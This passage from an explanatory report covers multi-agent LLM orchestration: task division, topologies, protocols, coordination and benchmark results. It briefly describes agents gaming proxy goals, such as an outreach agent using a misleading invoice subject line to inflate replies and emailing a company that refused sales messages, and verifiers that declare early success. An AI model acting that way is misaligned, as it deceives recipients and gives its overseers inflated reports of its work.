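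After each search, a sub-agent assesses the results, looks for gaps and adjusts its next query. The lead agent can't intervene while this is happening. If a sub-agent has misread its brief, it will finish the wrong job before anyone corrects it, so a vague brief can cost a whole round of work. (Claude Code has since relaxed the waiting. By April 2026, its main agent kept working while sub-agents ran in the background, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).)

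Once the sub-agents report back, the lead agent can change its strategy and start more sub-agents. For example, if the sub-agent studying wages finds that they make no difference, the lead agent can stop researching wages and look into software costs instead.

The system stops when the lead agent judges that it has enough information. A separate citation agent then uses the collected documents to match each claim in the report with a source. No formula defines "enough", and Anthropic's early agents often misjudged it. Some continued after they had sufficient results, and some searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The client acquisition run has clearer limits in its target and budget, but clients sign so late that the orchestrator has to decide whether to continue long before the final count is available.

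### By function or by market

Anthropic's later *Building multi-agent systems* says that teams often make the mistake of dividing work by type, with one agent writing a piece of software, another testing it and a third reviewing it. The tester doesn't know why the writer made its choices, and more of that context is lost at each handoff. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the experiment, so the result is an example of the problem rather than a measure of it.

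The guide recommends dividing work by context instead, so that tasks requiring the same knowledge stay with the same agent. Researching market trends in Asia and in Europe can be split between two agents, because neither needs the other's material. Successive phases of the same work should stay with one agent.

The invented run divides client acquisition in the way the guide advises against, because finding a company, qualifying it and writing to it are successive phases of the same work. The system could instead divide the work by market segment. One agent could take food producers, another furniture and joinery, and a third metalworking. Each would find, qualify and write to the companies in its own segment.

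| | By function | By market segment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's work | One step for every company | All three steps for about 1,700 companies |
| Handoffs about individual companies | 5,000 from finding to qualifying, 2,000 from qualifying to writing | None between these steps |
| What the agents must share | Criteria and a table format | Prices, the budget, and lists of refusals and of companies already contacted |
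| Likely error | A relevant fact has no column | Two agents write to the same company |
| Who can send email | One agent | All three |

Under the segment division, the agent that reads Corin Bakery's contact page also decides whether to write to the bakery, so the request is in its own history. That would probably have prevented the unwanted email. But at a dozen web pages per company, each segment agent would read about 20,000 pages, far more than a context window holds. The software would have to cut or compress the history, and the request could be lost. The agent would be less likely to lose such a request if it finished with each company before starting on the next.

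Dividing the work by segment can lead two agents to contact the same company. Dunmore Joinery makes fitted kitchens, so if the firm added a fourth agent for building trades, both that agent and the furniture agent might find Dunmore. Anthropic warns that parallel workers don't know when their results affect each other's, and that their outputs may conflict. Ana Reyes could get two emails with different prices. A shared list of contacted companies would prevent this if every agent checked it before writing and updated it immediately afterwards.

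There are also good reasons to keep some division by function. Anthropic itself recommends specialised agents when one agent would have too many tools, often 20 or more, and its example gives the customer database, marketing software and messaging to separate agents. A firm can also supervise one agent that sends email more easily than three. The bookkeeping firm could let the segment agents research and draft, and have a single agent check each draft against the shared lists and send it. This restores 2,000 handoffs, but they come after the decisions that require the most knowledge of the company.

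### Sub-agents as four-part descriptions

In *AOrchestra*, the orchestrator designs a new sub-agent for each sub-goal. It describes every agent as a tuple, an ordered list of four parts:

Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*)

*I* is the instruction, including what counts as success. *C* is the context, meaning the earlier findings that the orchestrator chooses to pass on. *T* is the set of tools, and *M* is the language model that does the work. To qualify Dunmore, the orchestrator might set *I* to "decide whether this company meets the three criteria", *C* to Dunmore's row, *T* to web search and database lookup, and *M* to a cheap model.

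The orchestrator can take only two actions. Delegate(Φ) creates a sub-agent and returns its report, and Finish(*y*) ends the run with the answer *y*. The orchestrator never searches the web or runs a command itself. It chooses each sub-goal after seeing the previous report, so there is no complete plan at the start.

One published run shows how much a plan can change. The goal was to find how many figures in a set of twelve Chinese zodiac animals, shown in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, have a visible hand. The orchestrator's first brief suggested catalogue numbers recalled from training, but these belonged to unrelated drawings, and the second brief told the next sub-agent not to use them. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time after finding that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this finding in the sixth brief. By the seventh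 attempt, the orchestrator suspected that the answer was 11. It had more sub-agents check the other figures, then correctly answered 11 after ten attempts, at a cost of $3.06. A brief can spread the orchestrator's mistakes as well as its knowledge, and the system recovered here because a sub-agent could check the catalogue numbers.

The researchers also tested how much context to pass on, using 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of searching and reading. They report that 96% of answers were correct when the orchestrator selected the context, 86% when sub-agents received only the instruction, and 84% when they received the orchestrator's entire history. These averages don't match the paper's scores by difficulty level, which work out to 92%, 84% and 84%. By those figures, selecting the context produced four more correct answers out of 50 than either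 alternative. This is modest evidence that too much context can hurt as well as too little.

With Gemini 3 Flash in every role, *AOrchestra* answered 80.0% of GAIA questions, compared with 66.1% for the best rival system on the same model. It also led on command-line tasks (52.9% against 34.3%) and software repairs (82% against 64%). But when the sub-agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a simpler coding agent on that model did better on software repairs (84% against 76%). These scores don't isolate the effect of dividing the goal, because the system also has a separate model that reviews what each sub-agent did, and the orchestrator can make up to ten attempts.

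### Sub-agents that divide their own goals

A sub-agent can act as an orchestrator for its own sub-goal. An agent responsible for food producers could divide its 1,700 companies by county, and each county agent could divide its share by trade. *Orchestral AI* describes a framework in which sub-agents can start further sub-agents in this way, a process called recursion.

The number of agents grows quickly with each level of delegation. If every agent divides its goal into five, three levels of sub-agents contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 agents, and five levels contain 3,905. A depth limit restricts this growth. The software gives the orchestrator a number, gives each sub-agent a number one lower than that of the agent that delegated to it, and withholds the delegation tool from any agent whose number is zero. On GAIA, *AOrchestra* in effect uses a limit of one, because its sub-agents get tools for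 searching, reading pages, running code and analysing images and sound, but none for delegating.

*Orchestral AI* describes other controls that a developer can add, including a cap on the number of rounds in an agent's loop and a check that rejects tool calls once spending passes a set amount, but it states no depth limit. A spending cap stops runaway growth, but the goal can still change as it passes from one level to the next. At each level another agent rewrites the goal in its own words, and a restriction such as "do not contact anyone who has refused" reaches the lowest-level agents only if every brief repeats it.

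### Training an orchestrator

Most orchestrators are general-purpose models with a carefully written prompt. Developers can also train a model specifically to divide and delegate, and for that they need a definition of good orchestration. *AOrchestra* gives this one:

maximise E[ 1{success} − λ · cost ]

The first term is 1 if the system achieves the user's goal and 0 if it doesn't. The cost can be money, tokens, tool calls or time, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily it counts. E is the average over many runs. In the system's own results on GAIA, a single agent running on Gemini 3 Flash answered 49.1% of the questions at $0.07 each, while the orchestrated system answered 80.0% at $0.79. The extra $0.72 per question is worth paying only if a correct answer is worth more than about $2.33, which corresponds to a λ below 0.43 per dollar.

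*AOrchestra* didn't train on this objective directly. One experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 2,000 recorded orchestrations by Gemini 3 Flash. With Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator, accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, but the cost per question also rose, from $0.36 to $0.68, since imitation doesn't reward saving money. Another experiment left the model unchanged and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 revise the orchestrator's prompt over five rounds, based on the results and costs of sample runs. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, a gain of five questions out of 165, and the cost per question fell from $0.70 to $0.57.

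Reinforcement learning goes further than imitation. The model tries different decisions, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator this way in *E3-ORCH*. It first sets a milestone, a checkable intermediate result such as "a verified list of 200 food producers". It then plans the work for that milestone as a graph, in which each node is a subtask assigned to an agent and each arrow means that one subtask needs another's output. Subtasks with no unfinished prerequisites run in parallel. The orchestrator sets the next milestone only after seeing the results.

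A run contains many decisions but has only one outcome, so it is hard to tell which decisions deserve the credit. Liu and colleagues return to a decision in a finished run, keep everything that came before it, have the model decide again, and rerun the rest. Since the alternatives share the same history, a consistent difference in their outcomes is probably due to the decision. Each decision then gets a combined score:

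*A* = λ₁ · *A*(performance) + λ₂ · *A*(cost) + λ₃ · *A*(completeness)

Each *A* on the right measures how far the decision's reward is above or below the average for decisions of the same kind. The performance reward depends on how often the runs that followed the decision ended in a correct answer, adjusted for small samples, so one success in one run gives a reward of 0.83 and four in four give 0.996. The cost reward compares the decision with its alternatives from the same point. The completeness reward is 1 if the milestone or plan is correctly formatted and can be carried out, and 0 otherwise.

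On seven benchmarks, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. With GPT-5-mini as the sub-agents' model, it scored 45.7% on GAIA, compared with 43.1% for the next-best orchestrator and 29.1% for a single agent that alternated between reasoning and tool calls. Its performance per price-weighted token of sub-agent output was also 1.16 to 1.59 times as high. The cost reward accounts for much of that saving. Without it, the sub-agents used 24% to 82% more tokens, though performance fell by less than two points.

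The trained model also learned to choose sub-agents according to the task. It raised the share of calls to the weaker, cheaper agent from 62% to 77% on GAIA and cut that share from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. These results show that orchestration can be trained, at least in small models. The trained orchestrator and its competitors all used Qwen2.5-7B, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small trained orchestrator would beat a current frontier model with a good prompt.

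### Sub-goals as imperfect stand-ins

A sub-agent needs a sub-goal that it can check while it is working. "Win ten clients" would be a poor one for the outreach agent, because clients sign weeks later and their decisions depend partly on the salesperson. "Get 100 replies" is better, because the agent can easily count replies and they normally lead to clients. But it is a stand-in for the ultimate goal, and works only as long as replies keep leading to clients.

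On the orchestrator's assumptions, each reply was worth a tenth of a client. This was true only of replies from interested companies:

clients = 0.10 × replies from interested companies

Every reply counted toward the sub-goal, so the 40 people who wrote back to ask about an invoice helped the outreach agent reach its target without adding a client. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

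An agent can also meet its sub-goal honestly while the ultimate goal fails. If far fewer replies lead to meetings than the orchestrator assumed, the firm misses its goal of ten clients even though the market research, prospecting, qualification and outreach agents all meet their targets. The fault then lies in the orchestrator's assumptions. Other failures come from requirements that no sub-goal includes. The firm's owner surely didn't want to annoy the local bakery, but none of the six sub-goals includes avoiding complaints.

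The orchestrator could choose a measure closer to the outcome. If the outreach agent had to produce 50 meetings, the invoice subject line would not help it. But meetings are fewer than replies and come later, so the agent would take longer to learn which messages work, and it could still inflate the number by offering gift cards to anyone who attends. Dividing the work by market segment would let the sub-goals match the outcome more closely. The three segment agents could aim for four, three and three signings, which add up to the ultimate goal. But signings are too few and come too late to guide daily work, so each agent would still need a measure such as reply count.

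A second agent can check the work, but it also needs a stand-in for the goal. Anthropic describes an "early victory problem", in which a checking agent runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. The company recommends exact instructions, such as running the full set of tests and reporting all failures, rather than "make sure it works". Anthropic's 2026 guide reports that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it gets. A useful verifier for the outreach agent would check that the subject line describes the offer and that the recipient company's website doesn't refuse sales messages, but someone has to think of those criteria first.

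To address the same problem, *AOrchestra*'s prompts include an instruction for the orchestrator to compare a report of "done" with the original task, and a template for cases where the sub-agent tested only part of what the task required. Including the user's original question in a sub-agent's prompt may also help the sub-agent notice when its sub-goal doesn't serve that question, though the experiment on context didn't test this.

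Training can tie sub-goals more closely to the ultimate goal. The completeness reward used by Liu and colleagues is a proxy, so a well-formatted plan that covers only half of the task can still earn full marks. Their performance reward corrects for this by scoring each milestone and plan on whether the final answer was right. This is possible because every training question has a known answer or an immediate simulated result. For client acquisition, the equivalent is a signed contract at the end of the quarter. A developer who couldn't wait that long would have to train on an earlier signal such as replies, which would give the invoice subject line a very high score.

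## How are the agents coordinated?

Once the orchestrator has set the sub-goals, the system needs rules for how the agents exchange results, whose decision stands when they disagree, and when they stop. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) treats these rules as a separate layer, which a developer can change without changing the model, the tools or the available information. The most visible part of that layer is the topology, meaning which agents can message which others.

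### Four topologies

Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an independent topology, each sub-agent sends its output to an aggregator and receives nothing from the others. The aggregator in their study only joins the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote, so it can't correct a wrong answer. The bookkeeping firm's six sub-agents couldn't work this way, because the qualification agent needs the prospecting agent's table. Three agents could if each did the whole job for a different market segment.

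In a centralized topology, each sub-agent exchanges messages only with the orchestrator. The prospecting agent would return its table to the orchestrator, which would pass it to the qualification agent. If replies to the outreach agent's messages also went through the orchestrator, it could notice that 40 people were asking about an invoice. But Anthropic warns that the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck. When one sub-agent finds something that matters to another, the orchestrator has to recognise this and pass it on.

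In a decentralized topology, every agent can write to every other without an orchestrator. The agents revise their work over several rounds until they agree or reach the round limit. The six sub-agents would have 15 links between them, compared with six links to an orchestrator. The scheduling agent could object that many of the replies were about an invoice, but it couldn't make the outreach agent drop the subject line.

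A hybrid topology has an orchestrator and some direct links between sub-agents. The invented run is closest to this topology because the rows and summaries go directly from one sub-agent to the next, while the orchestrator sets the targets and receives weekly totals. The orchestrator could order the outreach agent to drop the invoice line, but it has no reason to do so based on the totals.

Kim and colleagues also work out how the number of model calls grows. In their formulas, *n* is the number of sub-agents, *k* is the maximum number of steps each takes per round, *r* is the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, *d* is the number of discussion rounds in a decentralized system, and *p* is the number of extra rounds in which sub-agents write to each other directly. The example column uses *n* = 6, *k* = 10, *r* = *d* = 3 and *p* = 1. It is only a rough guide because the formulas give rates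 of growth.

| Topology | Who can overrule a sub-agent | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No sub-agents | *k* | 10 |
| Independent | Nobody | *nk* + 1 | 61 |
| Decentralized | Nobody | *dnk* + 1 | 181 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator, if its policy allows | *rnk* + *r* | 183 |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator, if its policy allows | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 184 |

The number of agents is multiplied by the number of rounds, so a second round doubles the work of every sub-agent. The figure for hybrid systems is probably too low. Elsewhere in the same paper, the formula is (*r* + *p*)*nk*, which counts an exchange between sub-agents as a full round of work and gives 240 calls. The measurements also suggest a higher figure, since hybrid systems had the most coordination overhead. Compared with a single agent, it was 515% for hybrid systems, 285% for centralized, 263% for decentralized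 and 58% for independent ones.

Larger systems can nest these patterns. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* describes a programming team in which the main orchestrator communicates with only two "feature leads", and each lead starts two or three specialists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists the swarm, in which agents have no fixed links and the pattern emerges as they hand work to each other.

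### Messages, shared memory and events

When agents send each other prose, the software can check that a message has the required parts and have the agent resend it if any are missing, but it can't easily check the meaning. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error in any of them. For example, "Reyes prefers mornings" might become "Reyes is free in the mornings" and then "Reyes is not available after noon".

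Agents can also coordinate through shared memory, a store that several of them use. Han and Zhang (2025) adapted an old form of shared memory, the blackboard, to language models in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*. Every agent can read everything on the board. The board's current content determines which agents act next, and this repeats until the agents reach a consensus. If the prospecting agent had written "Corin Bakery asks not to receive sales offers" on such a board, the outreach agent could have read it even if no one had planned a column for it.

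In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a more restrictive memory. The orchestrator and the sub-agents all write to it, but only the orchestrator reads it. It holds the analysis of the question, the steps so far, the tool results and the sub-goals, which the orchestrator uses to rebuild a short summary at every step. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, the system used 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per question. A single agent on the same model used 19,500 when it reasoned explicitly and reread its whole history at each turn. With explicit reasoning turned off in both, the multi-agent system took 7.9 seconds per question and the single agent took 21.8. The single agent had neither the memory nor the sub-agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the memory's effect, though shorter inputs could plausibly explain much of the saving.

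When only the orchestrator reads the memory, sub-agents also can't pick up each other's mistakes or warnings directly. The outreach agent would see the bakery's request only if the orchestrator copied it into the brief.

When several agents read and write to a shared store, they can act on different versions of the facts. Two segment agents might check the list of contacted companies at the same moment, both find that Dunmore isn't on it, and both write to Ana Reyes. In *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) call this consistency problem the most pressing open challenge for multi-agent memory. Parts of the problem have well-known remedies, such as locking a record while one agent uses it, keeping numbered versions, or giving each agent its own part of the store. Claude Code's experimental agent teams use file locks, a shared task list,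 and direct messages between agents.

In an event-driven system, agents start work in response to events. Agents publish events to a shared channel called a message bus, and a router delivers each event to the agents that have subscribed to that type. When Reyes agrees to talk, a "meeting requested" event could start the scheduling agent without the orchestrator. The firm could later add an agent for data-protection questionnaires without changing the other six. Anthropic cautions that a chain of events is harder to trace than one orchestrator's decisions, and that the router fails silently when it misclassifies or drops an event. If the router misclassified Reyes's answer as an out-of-office reply, nobody would write back and no error would appear.

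Events can also save money during long waits. In *FAME* (2026), the orchestrator saves its state, hands a long job to another agent and shuts down. When the job finishes, a callback (an automatic message) restores the state and restarts the orchestrator. This would suit client acquisition, where days can pass between an email and its reply.

### Open protocols for tools and agents

A company that builds all its own agents can choose its own message format, but agents and tools from different companies need a common one. As of late 2026, two open standards cover most of these cases. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, so it could link the records agent to the customer database. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. If Reyes had a digital assistant from another vendor, the scheduling agent could message it through A2A to arrange the meeting.

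Under A2A, an agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, tracks its status and receives the result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google launched the protocol in April 2025, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. The first stable version, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures that let an agent verify who issued a card. The foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, reports more than 150 supporting organisations and names several systems in production. In one of them, Huawei's phone assistant passes tasks to agents inside apps.

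Support for A2A does not guarantee its use, however. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms were using it in November 2026. The stable version also broke compatibility with earlier ones. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, the status "working" has become "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so an agent built for the old format may fail to recognise the new status.

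MCP is much more widely established. In July 2026 the project's own site, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the scale is still large. The version released that month made the protocol's core stateless, meaning a server can answer each request without remembering previous ones.

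Neither protocol determines whether a brief is complete or a result correct. A flawless A2A message could still leave out the bakery's request.

### Waiting for every result or working on

An orchestrator can start several sub-agents at once and wait for all of them, or continue working and take in each result as it arrives. Waiting is synchronous coordination, and working on is asynchronous. If *K* sub-agents run in parallel and the orchestrator waits for all of them, the gain in speed over running them one after another is

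speed-up = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ) / (longest *t* + coordination time)

where each *t* is the time one sub-agent needs. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) includes a proof that the gain can reach *K* only if all the sub-agents take equally long and coordination takes no time. *EffGen* (2026) reports gains of up to 4.5 times in practice. If three segment agents need 20, 30 and 70 minutes, and combining their results takes 5, the run takes 75 minutes instead of 120, which makes it 1.6 times as fast. Two of the agents have nothing to do for at least 40 of those minutes.

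Running the sub-agents asynchronously can use that idle time and gives the orchestrator more chances to steer them. If the agent for food producers reports after 20 minutes that many companies state on their contact pages that they don't accept sales messages, the orchestrator can tell the other two agents to look for such statements while they are still working. But waiting for all the results makes it easier to keep the work consistent, because the orchestrator has them all before it acts on any. When sub-agents run asynchronously, a result may describe a situation that has changed since the sub-agent started, or contradict a step the orchestrator has already taken.

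*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models cope with this. It tested nine models on 200 tasks, such as repairing software and coordinating restaurant deliveries, with the same model as orchestrator and sub-agents. The sub-agents always worked in parallel, and the orchestrator received their results either all together at the end or one at a time while it kept working. On average, the systems completed 29.7% of the tasks when results arrived together and 26.0% when they arrived one at a time. All nine models did worse when results arrived one at a time, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight used more tokens.

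The drop is small but occurs in every model. It may not carry over fully to ordinary use, because the test software delayed results until awkward moments. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were also not the strongest available by autumn 2026.

Zeng and colleagues separately scored how the orchestrator handled one critical result in each task. Half of the score depended on whether the orchestrator made the necessary changes, kept the work that was still valid, avoided forbidden actions and repeated the right checks, and the other half depended on the final state. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1 out of 100, while prepared solutions scored at least 96.4. The average was only 8.6 when a sub-agent's report arrived twice and 12.2 when a sub-agent failed, partly because some runs ended before the critical result arrived. In client acquisition, mishandling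 a duplicate report could mean sending Reyes the same price range twice. Telling the orchestrator to rebuild its plan after every result raised the scores of the three models tested by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

The bookkeeping firm can't wait for 2,000 companies to answer before it books a meeting, so part of its run has to be asynchronous. It can still wait before steps it can't undo. For instance, the outreach agent could hold each email until it has both the verdict on the company and the result of the check for refusals.

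### Conflicts, checks and stopping

Agents sometimes return contradictory results. One might report that Dunmore has no accounts department, while another finds a finance manager on its staff page. The system can take a vote, average the answers or let one agent decide. Averaging suits numbers, such as estimates of the reply rate, because independent errors partly cancel out, whereas picking a single answer risks choosing an outlier. For a fact about Dunmore, it is better to check the staff page again. In *AdaptOrch* (2026), a lead agent reconciles inconsistent outputs. Async-RBench includes tasks with conflicting reports, where the orchestrator should follow the better evidence rather than simply the latest report. Models scored 31.2 on average on these tasks.

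A separate agent can check the work. In the loop that Anthropic describes, one agent produces a draft and a verifier either accepts it or returns it with specific feedback, such as "the subject line mentions an invoice that doesn't exist". *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design in which a final approver can send work back to the agent that did the task or to the one that tested it. A verifier helps only if it can recognise a bad result, which is not always easier than producing a good one.

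Checks on separate parts can also miss errors in the whole. Zeng and colleagues found plans in their sample of 106 runs that passed every local check but together exceeded the task's budget. If each of the three segment agents had a limit of $4,000, all three could stay within it and the firm could still spend $12,000, which is $2,000 over budget. The most common fault in that sample was unreliable verification, such as a test that printed a failure message without signalling that it had failed.

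A run can end after a fixed number of rounds, when the agents' answers are similar enough, when time or money runs out, or when a designated agent judges the result sufficient. Without a stopping rule, a writer and a verifier may pass the same draft back and forth indefinitely. Anthropic recommends limiting the number of attempts, after which the system refers the case to a person or returns its best draft with a warning. Agents that share a memory can also get stuck responding to each other's notes. One remedy is to stop after several cycles without new findings.

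Stopping too soon is also a risk. In one Async-RBench task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a sub-agent still had a required set of plans in its own workspace. The system then shut down and cancelled the sub-agent before it could deliver them. The client acquisition run could fail in the same way if it closed at the end of the quarter while companies that had just received a message were still deciding whether to reply.

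### Five structures on the same questions

Comparisons of multi-agent systems often change several things at once. If a system with more agents also runs more searches, any better results may come from the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore used the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools, basic prompt and length limit per call, and varied only the coordination. They let total computing differ and reported it as a cost.

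Each structure forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. All were settled after the model's training data ended. The agents could look up a market's details and past prices but couldn't search the web.

The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score has three parts:

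Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and was 0.249 here. Calibration error is high when, for example, events with a forecast of 80% happen only half the time. Discrimination is high when the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't.

| Structure | How it works | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Cost per question |
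|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | A researcher, an analyst and a forecaster work in turn | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | Three agents answer alone, and the system averages their answers | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator-specialist | A planner divides the question among three specialists and combines their answers | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
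| Peer-critique debate | Three agents read each other's answers and revise them, for two rounds | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Consensus alignment | Three agents revise until they differ by no more than 0.05, for up to three rounds | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

No structure beat the market's prices, which scored 0.152. The cost differences are large, though a program that reused repeated text more efficiently could narrow them. The differences in accuracy are much less certain. None of the ten pairwise t-tests reached the 5% significance level, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. A second method, which repeatedly resampled the questions, suggested that consensus alignment was worse than three of the other structures, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov treat this result as exploratory. They estimate that confirming its last place would take about 500 questions. The orchestrator-specialist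 structure cost three times as much as the independent ensemble, with no detectable difference in accuracy.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted a pattern of errors for each structure, and they count three of the five predictions as correct. That count is generous, because they expected agents that aligned with each other to be well calibrated around the point they converged on, but consensus alignment had the highest calibration error of any structure. The predicted weaknesses are still useful as a list of what to look for, and individual questions illustrate several of them.

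Discussion can suppress a correct minority view. The correct answer to a question about the price of crude oil turned out to be yes. The pipeline gave this a probability of 85%, the ensemble 58% and the orchestrator 55%, but the debating agents ended at 12% and the consensus agents at 15%. Forced agreement can also lead to a middling answer that the evidence doesn't support. Renate Reinsve received a Best Actress nomination, which the other four structures had given a probability of between 83% and 87%, while the consensus agents had converged on 35%.

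An ensemble's main weakness is that its models can share an error. Three copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and averaging their answers then produces a wrong answer that appears certain. With an orchestrator, a bad division of the question affects every specialist, and no specialist has the authority to change it.

In a pipeline, later agents build on whatever the first one provides. On a question about an American football game, the other four structures had no useful information and answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, and the outcome was yes. Its forecaster had received an analysis and treated it as a reason to move away from 50%, though almost no evidence supported it. The bookkeeping firm's sub-agents also work in a chain. If the market research agent based its profile of likely buyers on three unusual clients, the prospecting agent would still find 5,000 companies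 that fit, and every later step would treat the profile as settled.

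## When does dividing the work help, and when does it hurt?

None of the five structures in the forecasting experiment was a single agent, so the results can't show whether dividing the questions was worthwhile. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. Every structure had the same tools and task prompts, and the teams normally had three sub-agents.

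### One agent against four kinds of team

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combining facts from several websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | Office work, including customer records | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
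| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The last two columns give changes relative to the single agent's score. On the finance questions, the centralized teams raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, the independent teams lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%, so the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how well a system will do.

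WorkBench is the benchmark closest to client acquisition. Its 100 tasks cover email, calendars, project management, data analysis and customer records. The agent has 16 tools to choose from, and it passes a task only if it makes the expected sequence of tool calls. Centralized and hybrid teams both scored 1.2% below the single agent, which is practically no difference. (Another passage in the paper gives hybrid teams a score of 21% on WorkBench, which doesn't fit a drop of 1.2%.)

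Kim and colleagues tried to give every structure the same computing resources, and they report a matched average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the match seems incomplete. In their listed settings, a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while the sub-agents of a centralized team could take 45 in total (three agents, three steps each, five rounds). The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralized team 27.7. Their overall success rates were almost the same, at 46.6% and 46.3%, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that the team used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gain on the finance questions may therefore come from extra searching and not from dividing the work.

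### Finance questions and Minecraft recipes

The traces suggest why the two extremes had such different results. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and then continued one step at a time without searching broadly enough. A centralized team assigned news and regulation to one agent, the filings to another and the effect on operations to a third. Each could start without the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

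A PlanCraft task is a short chain of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team split this among three agents, one to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft. But the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can see the inventory, so the team needed only the crafting agent. Messages to and from the other two took up tokens that the team could have used for reasoning.

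Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when the parts of a task don't depend on each other. They reached this explanation by reading traces after seeing the results, so it is plausible for two benchmarks but still needs testing on new ones. They also tried to capture it in a complexity score from 0 to 1, where teams are supposed to help below about 0.40. The score doesn't explain the main contrast, between Finance Agent and PlanCraft, because their scores are nearly the same (0.407 and 0.419). It is also partly circular, since one of its three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark.

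Larger teams also talk more. In the study, the total number of turns *T* grew with the number of agents *n* roughly as

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

For six agents this gives about 69 turns, more than nine times the single agent's average. Under a fixed budget, each agent has little left for its own work, and Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents. Their own test of team size gave a less clear limit. Performance peaked at seven agents with the older, weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the decentralized teams on Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier.

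### The 45% ceiling

The study also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents is likely to worsen results if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination remains.

The number comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts a system's score from properties of the task, the model and the team. In that regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

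0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at *P* = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

In a later test on eight models and two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. GPT-5 nano repaired 5% of the software faults alone and 35% in a centralized team. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 70% alone and at most 55% in any team. The exception was GPT-5, which repaired 65% alone and 70% in a decentralized team.

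That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A team will probably beat a single agent that was unlucky on those tasks and fall short of one that was lucky, so chance alone produces some of the pattern that the rule predicts. WorkBench also goes against the rule, because the single agent averaged 62.9% there and decentralized teams still did slightly better.

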